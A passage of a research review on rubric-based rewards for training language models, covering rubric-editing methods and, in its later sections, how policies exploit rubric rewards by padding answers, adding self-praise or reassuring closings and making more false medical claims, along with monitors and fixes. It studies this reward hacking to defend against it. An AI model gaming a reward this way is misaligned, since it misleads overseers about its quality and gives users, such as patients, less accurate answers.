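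Prasad and colleagues name sycophancy as a future target for RLFR. In Fel and colleagues' DPO experiment, adjusting the reward of each answer worked poorly against sycophancy, but that result may not hold for reinforcement learning, where the policy writes its own answers.

RLFR's classification probe might also be able to estimate, with little compute, which of a user's claims are false, as Shapira and colleagues' penalty requires. Prasad and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on Gemma's own claims, so it would first have to work on users' claims.

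## Rewriting a rubric and training on the new version

A judge's rubric is easier to change than a probe, because a developer can rewrite a sentence and train the policy again. This is the shortest route from a diagnosis to a new objective. However, the effect of an edit is hard to measure, because further training changes the policy even if the rubric stays the same.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

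Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For each question, the models saw a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's guidance. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Two essential items in its rubric require the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. A pitfall item covers answers that recommend the full calculated dose, 780 milliequivalents, without mentioning the risks of overcorrection.

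They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these rubrics with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best policies were trained on the judge's overall rating rather than the weighted sum. Compared with policies trained on a plain 1–10 rating without a rubric, these showed relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini rates highly. That is less of a concern with GPQA-Diamond, where each question has a fixed answer.

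A smaller experiment, with training and test prompts both from HealthBench, compared several sources of reward.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a language model without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric by a language model with the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |

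Gunjal and colleagues also tried deleting items, the simplest kind of edit. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but deleting every pitfall item left it at 37.2%. The full rubrics scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in a seemingly similar one, so differences of about a point may be noise. The pitfall result is discouraging because a developer would naturally put a rule against invented facts there. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

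Two later methods instead revise a rubric after looking at the mistakes that a policy has made.

### How RubricOpt chooses an edit

*RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the trained policy propose edits to the rubric. The same rubric applies to every prompt. Its eight clauses cover qualities such as valid reasoning, factual grounding and conciseness, and each states what to prefer and what to avoid.

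This rubric is not a reward. The policy learns by DPO from a fixed set of labelled pairs, and the rubric is extra text in the prompt. The loss for a pair is

−log sigmoid(β · [g(chosen) − g(rejected)]),

where g(y) is the average, over the tokens of answer y, of how much more log-probability the policy gives them than the frozen reference model does. Both models see the rubric when they compute these probabilities. Every pair comes with the rubric in the first tenth of training, fewer and fewer do after that, and none does in the last tenth. Chen and colleagues then test the policy without the rubric.

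The labels stay the same, but the rubric still affects what the policy learns from them. In a test on 7,253 pairs, the updates with and without the rubric had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.79, where 1 means identical directions.

After a round of training, the policy reviews its own answers on six benchmarks, together with a judge's comments or the correct solutions. The review has five steps.

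1. For each benchmark, the policy lists behaviour to preserve, failures, and possible gaps in the rubric.
2. It looks for patterns across benchmarks, rates the evidence as strong, moderate or weak, and records contradictions.
3. It assigns each recurring failure to a clause and decides whether the clause already covers it. If the clause states the problem in full, the policy has simply failed to learn it, and the wording stays.
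4. If the clause covers the failure only partly or not at all, the policy may propose the smallest edit that would close the gap.
5. It audits the new rubric.

An ordinary program then accepts an edit only if it traces back to a finding that the old clause did not fully cover a failure. The edit must also keep at least 60% of the clause's content words, stay within a length limit, and contain no numbers, examples or benchmark names. These checks protect the clause's wording better than its meaning, since adding "not" could reverse the meaning while keeping every old word.

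The program is stricter than the policy's own audit, which once approved all eight clauses of a rubric that the program then rejected. In the main experiment, the clause on checking one's work had the strongest record of failures, but it already described the problem. The policy still proposed a rewrite, which the program rejected because the new version dropped part of the original clause.

Only the edit to the clause on factual grounding passed. The clause already instructed the policy to avoid invented facts and unsupported assertions, but it accepted claims based on "common knowledge" without defining the term. The edit added seven words, changing this to "explicitly sourced common knowledge" and adding "inferences from vague common knowledge" to the things to avoid.

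### The same training with and without the edit

To measure the effect of those seven words, Chen and colleagues trained two copies of the same Qwen3-4B policy for a second round, one with the old rubric and the other with the edited one. Both runs used the same pairs in the same order, and the rubric appeared with the same pairs in each. The reference model, settings and random seed were also the same.

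BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks and MATH-Hard contains competition mathematics. On MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and WildBench, a language model judges open-ended answers.

| Benchmark | After round one | Round two, old rubric | Round two, edited rubric | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (%) | 14.96 | 18.05 | 17.80 | −0.25 |
| MATH-Hard (%) | 64.18 | 63.82 | 63.72 | −0.10 |
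| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.930 | 6.419 | 6.825 | +0.406 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 | −0.1 |
| WildBench (out of 10) | 3.727 | 3.781 | 3.836 | +0.055 |

Without the copy that kept the old rubric, a developer could easily have credited the edit for the rise on BBH and blamed it for the fall on MT-Bench. BBH rose by 2.84 points with the edit but by 3.09 without it, and MT-Bench fell by 0.105 with the edit but by 0.511 without it.

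The gain on MT-Bench is the only sizeable effect, and it comes from one random seed. Sharing the seed removes some differences between the two copies, but it doesn't show how much the gap would vary across seeds. Other results suggest that MT-Bench scores change easily. In the first round, Chen and colleagues trained policies on four versions of the rubric that differed by whole groups of clauses, and the policies' scores ranged from 6.61 to 6.93. It would be surprising if a seven-word edit reliably mattered more than several clauses. The experiment therefore shows that the two policies differed, but not that the edit improves policies on average.

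The policy had also based its edit on feedback from questions that Chen and colleagues reused in the final comparison. They describe the result as adaptation to that feedback and call for tests on tasks not used in the revision.

None of the five benchmarks measures hallucination. An answer on BBH or MATH-Hard is right or wrong for reasons that mostly have little to do with sourcing, and the paper's own analysis makes this precise. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a small update, adding the rubric changes the chance of success on a task in proportion to

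p(1 − p) · (D · a + R).

Here p is the current chance of success. For each of the eight clauses, D lists how much higher successful answers score than failed ones, and a lists how strongly the rubric pushes the policy towards answers that score well on that clause. D · a multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and R is whatever the clauses don't capture.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the entry in D for factual grounding is 0.03 for BBH and 0.05 for MATH-Hard, so an edit that made the policy better grounded would hardly change either score. The entry is largest for TruthfulQA, at 0.15, but the matched comparison excludes that benchmark. The training data may also have been an obstacle, because the two answers differed in factual grounding in only 15% of the pairs.

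In a separate experiment on another preference dataset, the TruthfulQA score did rise, from 53.7% to 55.2%, after a second round of training on a rubric with three edited clauses, including the one on grounding. Accuracy on MATH-Hard fell from 43.4% to 37.1% in the same round. Chen and colleagues did not train a copy with the old rubric in this experiment, so we can't tell whether the edits caused either change.

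### MetaRubric: clearer wording for the same requirement

In RubricOpt the rubric only accompanies the training pairs, whereas *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises rubrics that serve as the reward, mostly for medical questions. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, but a policy got full credit for merely noting that guidelines differ between regions. An item that says "asks for the patient's location" is less open to this mistake than one that says "considers the patient's location".

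Learning from the policy's answers risks lowering the rubric's standard, because that is the easiest way to make the rubric fit them. Fan and Yoon therefore anchor revisions to each prompt's initial rubric. A revision may clarify what an item means but not change what it requires.

They also write a counterfactual version of each prompt that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age from 40 to 60, and label how each item should change. An item about age-dependent screening might require different advice, while an item about plain language should stay the same. The method uses these labels to determine what the original requirement means under the new facts, so that a revision doesn't apply one patient's details to another.

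After each stage of training, a language model receives the anchor, the current rubric and one of the policy's answers, and may rewrite one unclear item. The new wording must raise the judge's agreement with a reference panel by more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, on answers to 20 held-out pairs of prompts. The panel gives its verdicts using the original items, before it sees the revision. The new wording must then pass a separate review, which rejects wording that weakens a requirement the policy has not met, rewards generic language, or introduces a new aim.

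The second test addresses the main danger directly, but neither test is fully independent. GPT-5.4-mini judges the training answers, proposes the revisions, reviews them and serves as the reference panel, in separate calls. If it misunderstands a medical requirement, it may do so in every role. The threshold for agreement is also so low, at less than half a pair out of 20, that a revision could pass by luck.

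By the end of training, the method had revised 45% of the 10,448 items for HealthBench and lengthened the average item from 40.8 to 46.3 words. (It is unclear how this fits with the published settings, which allow at most one proposal per stage.)

Besides changing the rubric's wording, MetaRubric adjusts the weights of groups of items that the policy often fails. For each item, it marks the answer on meeting the requirement, containing the required content, and supporting it with evidence, then uses the lowest of the three marks as the item's score. A further reward depends on whether a small language model can answer factual questions using only the policy's answer.

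The table compares the full method with ordinary GRPO and with the best of three other reinforcement learning algorithms. In PubMedQA, the model answers yes, no or maybe to a question about a medical abstract. The HealthBench-Hard score covers only the accuracy of the answers, so it comes closest of these scores to measuring hallucination.

| Policy | Test | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
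|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA (%) | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| | HealthBench-Hard (%) | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA (%) | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| | HealthBench-Hard (%) | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | PubMedQA (%) | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| | HealthBench-Hard (%) | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric beat GRPO in every comparison, including two tests with dental X-rays. But its lead is much smaller over the other algorithms, none of which revises the rubric. For Gemma-e2b, changing the algorithm accounted for 19.2 of the 20.4 points that MetaRubric gained on PubMedQA. For Qwen3-8B, the remaining lead of 0.2 points amounts to one question out of 500. Fan and Yoon, too, used one seed for each policy.

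Freezing both the rubric's wording and its weights, while keeping the rest of the method, lowered Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard by 3.17 points, and the wording mattered more than the weights. The drop supports revising the rubric, although it implies that the frozen version would score 9.85%, below ordinary GRPO.

Their other test comes closer to what a developer with an edited rubric would do. They trained the original model from the start on the final rubric from a completed run, without revising it further. The model's HealthBench-Hard score rose from 8.83% before training to 9.04%, only 5% of the full method's improvement. On one of the X-ray tests, the share was 21%. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of revisions matters because each revision responds to the errors the policy is making at the time. They may be right, but GRPO with the original rubric reached 10.56% on HealthBench-Hard.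 If the two runs are otherwise comparable, the revised rubric was no better than the original for training a policy from the start.

### Editing a rubric recovered from a reward model

Neither method begins with a rubric that describes an existing reward model. Sodhi and colleagues left open whether editing such a rubric would lead to a better policy. A web search in October 2026 found no experiment that answers this question, though it could have missed a recent one. *Rubric-ARROW* (2026) trains a rubric-based reward model and then a policy, but it compares this reward with other rewards, not with one based on an edited version of its rubric.

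RubricOpt and MetaRubric would also be the wrong tools for the edit that Population A's rubric seems to need. Both methods treat the original rubric's aims as correct and at most clarify its wording. RubricOpt leaves a clause alone if it already states the requirement in full, and MetaRubric's reviewer rejects edits that introduce a new aim. The line that favours taking the user's premise as valid is already clear, but the developer objects to its aim. A person would have to decide that the judge should reward correcting a false premise instead, and write the new line.

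Chen and colleagues' comparison is still a good model for testing such an edit because it includes the necessary control, a second policy trained with the unedited rubric. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The test prompts should include false premises that weren't used to find the flaw, as well as true premises to catch a policy that has learned to dispute everything.

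## How trained models exploit rubric rewards

A policy can earn a high rubric reward without giving a good answer. The judge may credit a rubric item that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may have a fault that no item covers. A developer needs to know which has happened, because a more accurate judge fixes only the first problem.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The rubric has three items of equal weight. The answer should:

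- advise against ibuprofen and explain that the combination raises the risk of bleeding
- suggest paracetamol instead
- tell the patient to check with a doctor or pharmacist.

The policy answers: "It's best to avoid ibuprofen. Take paracetamol instead, which doesn't affect warfarin at any dose. Check with your pharmacist if you're unsure."

The judge wrongly gives full marks to the answer, which never mentions bleeding and should score only 2/3. The answer's claim about paracetamol is also false, since regular high doses can strengthen warfarin's effect, but the rubric has no item for false claims. If the policy added a sentence about bleeding, even a perfect judge would give the answer full marks.

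### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study the two failures separately. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO to train policies on medical and science questions, each question with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues did, and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the choice of judge.

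Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The medical policy's score on HealthBench rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge had reached 31.6% by then. Wrongly credited items also increased when training started from larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

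The figures for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret. In a separate check, it agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited items by the type of error.

| Error | Share | What it would look like in the warfarin example |
|---|---|---|
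| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The judge credits the first item for "avoid ibuprofen" alone |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The judge assumes that this advice implies a warning about bleeding |
| Accepting something related or merely on topic | 29.4% | The judge accepts "the two drugs can interact" as a warning about bleeding |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The grading instructions already required both judges to withhold credit unless an answer met every part of an item. Splitting the first warfarin item into two might work better than another reminder, though the researchers did not test this.

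### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models as a panel throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper diagnostic, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions. They then measure how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

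gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it.

If the averages are −1.0 and −0.8, the gap is −0.2. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. Answers written with the rubric make a good target because, by the panel's verdicts, the untrained model met about 75% of the medical rubrics when it could see them and 25% when it couldn't. Training never brought the policy without the rubric close to 75%.

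Within each training run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing at about the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward was still rising. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

The diagnostic probably can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it compares the policy with its own attempt to satisfy that rubric. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between the two kept narrowing until the end of training, which looks like steady progress, but judges who did not see the rubric disagreed.

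### What the rubrics left out

The three panel models compared answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B, once with the rubric and once without it. On 432 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie. Of these, the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 when it had the rubric and the original model on 355 when it did not.

The panel also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

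| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges also had criteria. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. But patients need accurate answers, and training on the rubric had made the answers less accurate.

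Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward inclusion too much. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to items that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion items that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

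When the policy met more inclusion items on a given question, its answer tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of its claims that were false did not change (−0.01). The extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. These correlations don't prove that the rubric's balance caused the problem. The researchers propose testing this by reweighting the items or adding negative ones.

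An item such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" may not be enough to prevent factual errors. The rubrics already had some items of this kind, and the policy met slightly more of them after training (39.1%, up from 36.2%), even as the panel's ratings for factual correctness fell. But those items carried only 3.6% of the weight, so they had little influence on training.

A better judge still helped. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, overall quality fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

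### Adding a known bias to the judge

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bias of their own. Their reward is

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 · b,

where a second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. They train Qwen3-4B on the total but record the two parts separately. If the total climbs while the ordinary score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the bonus.

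The researchers tested four features on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of detailed instructions. They considered exploitation to have started at the step where the bonus added about 0.1 to the average reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Rewarded feature | Start on HealthBench | Start on VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tone: blessings and reassuring closings | Step 68 | Not during training |
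| Words: phrases such as "feel free" or "empower" | Step 91 | Step 116 |
| Format: a fixed three-part structure | Not during training | Step 301 |
| Self-praise: claims that the answer is good or meets the request | Step 460 | Step 478 |

The policy learned tone fastest, though only on medical questions, and favoured words next. Wang and colleagues explain this order by how strongly each feature was associated with successful answers early in training. They measured this as the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. The ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09 for tone and favoured words, so the ordinary score did little to discourage them. It was 0.53 to 0.57 for self-praise, so the policy had to give up some of its ordinary score to earn the bonus. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs, and a feature that was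 rare at first could also take longer to discover.

Self-praise took the longest to learn but lowered the HealthBench score the most. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the ordinary score alone. It scored 44.4 with the bonus for words, 43.2 with the bonus for tone, and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with a short trial run, but such a run could miss the most harmful bias because it takes longer to appear.

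Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect exploitation from training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards at each step, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may be using, counts how often it occurs, and searches for the step where it began to spread. The best version's estimate of that step was off by 20 steps on average over the six runs, and it cost about five cents per run. Two simpler monitors, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at fixed intervals, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

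All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent sometimes dated the exploitation correctly but misidentified the shortcut. On the run that rewarded reassuring closings, it reported "meta-commentary padding". A developer who relied on that description might correct the wrong part of the reward.

### Dropping rubric items at random

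A shortcut is most useful to a policy if the same rubric item rewards it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random part of each rubric at every step, keeping at least three items. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining items, so their rewards stay comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Dropout adds noise to the reward, especially for answers that depend on a single item, but on average it doesn't change which answers the reward favours. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 1 point on a single item, and another beats it by 0.1 points on each of ten items. If each item has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 0.5 points. But the first lead is either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.16. The training signal for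 the one-item shortcut is therefore less reliable. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on benchmarks with different rubrics. The table gives Claude's percentage scores for the 8B policies. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

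| Items dropped | HealthBench-Hard: best score | Late score | ResearchQA: best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the policy trained without dropout lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, and the policy trained with 50% dropout lost 16.4. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a much better policy than continuing to train with dropout, so developers who use dropout still need to stop training early.

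The evidence in medicine is also weak. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4B model trained on medical questions with 50% dropout. The two runs had late scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the policy without dropout. The largest reported gain on HealthBench-Hard comes from the better of those two runs. The gains on ResearchQA are more convincing because they appear at every model size and with both dropout rates.

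A variant called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. If two items state the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes both only a quarter of the time, while Block Dropout at the same rate removes both half the time. Block Dropout raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the runs the researchers compared. In the repeated medical setting, however, independent dropout did better in the earlier pair of runs.

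With 50% dropout, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 37% of the items on HealthBench-Hard, judged against Claude's verdicts, compared with 40% without dropout. Dropout also can't add an item missing from the rubric. In the warfarin example, no selection from the three items would penalise the false claim about paracetamol.

### Grouping items that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the exploitation to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed essential item by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric has ten items of equal weight, and an answer meets all of them except the advice to seek emergency care, so it scores 0.9. If the developer groups that item with three others and gives credit for the group only when all four are met, the answer scores 0.6. Adding the missing advice now raises the score by 0.4 instead of 0.1.

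The ProRubric method has a language model sort each rubric's items into two to five groups, which follow the stages of a medical protocol. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a clause that cancels the group's credit if the response fails in a specified way, such as by delaying urgent care. Each group's weight is the sum of its items' weights.

The researchers first edited an untrained model's answers to see how each reward would change. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Under ProRubric, the same edits changed the reward by +2.2 and −2.2 points.

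They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with several versions of the reward. They measured coverage with HealthBench's rubrics for individual questions, and appropriateness with criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One such criterion is whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
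| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original items in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original items, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum produced a 10,900-character response that met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case, while the ProRubric policy's 5,300-character response met both.

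The paper presents this as a challenge to Mahmoud and colleagues, who blame incomplete rubrics. Grouping the original items without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how a developer combines the items matters. But most of the loss remained, and incomplete rubrics could still explain it.

ProRubric also leaves much of the problem unsolved. Its policy still scores 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, and its answers average 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can increase it. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the ProRubric policy to the untrained model, while the other preferred the untrained model in 80% of the pairs it decided.

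In this test, a single overall rating based on the original rubric items did as well as ProRubric. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with this kind of reward. However, it gives developers no separate weights to adjust. ProRubric keeps two to five weights, so it is easier to edit than a single rating but harder to edit than the original list.

The only training method that raised appropriateness above its starting level was fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, on a public set of answers, each the best of six by its rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, but accuracy on a medical exam fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. The answers may have come from a stronger model, but the result still suggests that choosing among fixed answers with a rubric is safer than letting a policy search for new ones. Gaebler and colleagues' rubric has not yet been tested against such a search.

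### Applying the findings to sycophancy and hallucination

The experiments measured some of the relevant behaviour directly, but several applications are inferences.

| Application | Status |
|---|---|
| A judge's preference for reassuring closings or self-praise teaches a policy to add them | Tested, with a bonus that Wang and colleagues added themselves |
| A judge's preference for agreement teaches a policy to endorse false claims | Inferred |
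| Rubrics that mainly reward included content make answers less accurate | Mahmoud and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy; the cause is inferred |
| Dropout or grouping reduces sycophancy or hallucination | Inferred from general measures of quality |

An answer can end with reassurance and still correct the user, so a reassuring closing is not in itself sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a rubric's wording can make a policy agree too readily, but a judge might also favour agreement when the rubric never mentions it. If so, the policy would probably learn to agree early in training. Users are often right, so good answers often agree with them, and the ordinary score would do little to discourage agreement.

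Self-praise is closer to hallucination, because a policy that ends an answer with "all doses have been checked against current guidelines" is adding another false claim, which a judge may treat as evidence of accuracy.

Unsupported additions can raise a policy's average score even when the rubric penalises errors, just as guessing can when a judge accepts too many wrong answers. The judge may wrongly credit an invented dose under an item that asks for a dose, and also miss it under an item against false claims. Suppose each item is worth 1 point and the policy guesses the dose correctly 30% of the time. If the judge credits 20% of the wrong doses under the first item and penalises only half of them under the second, a guess gains 0.44 points on average and loses 0.35, so it scores higher than leaving the dose out.
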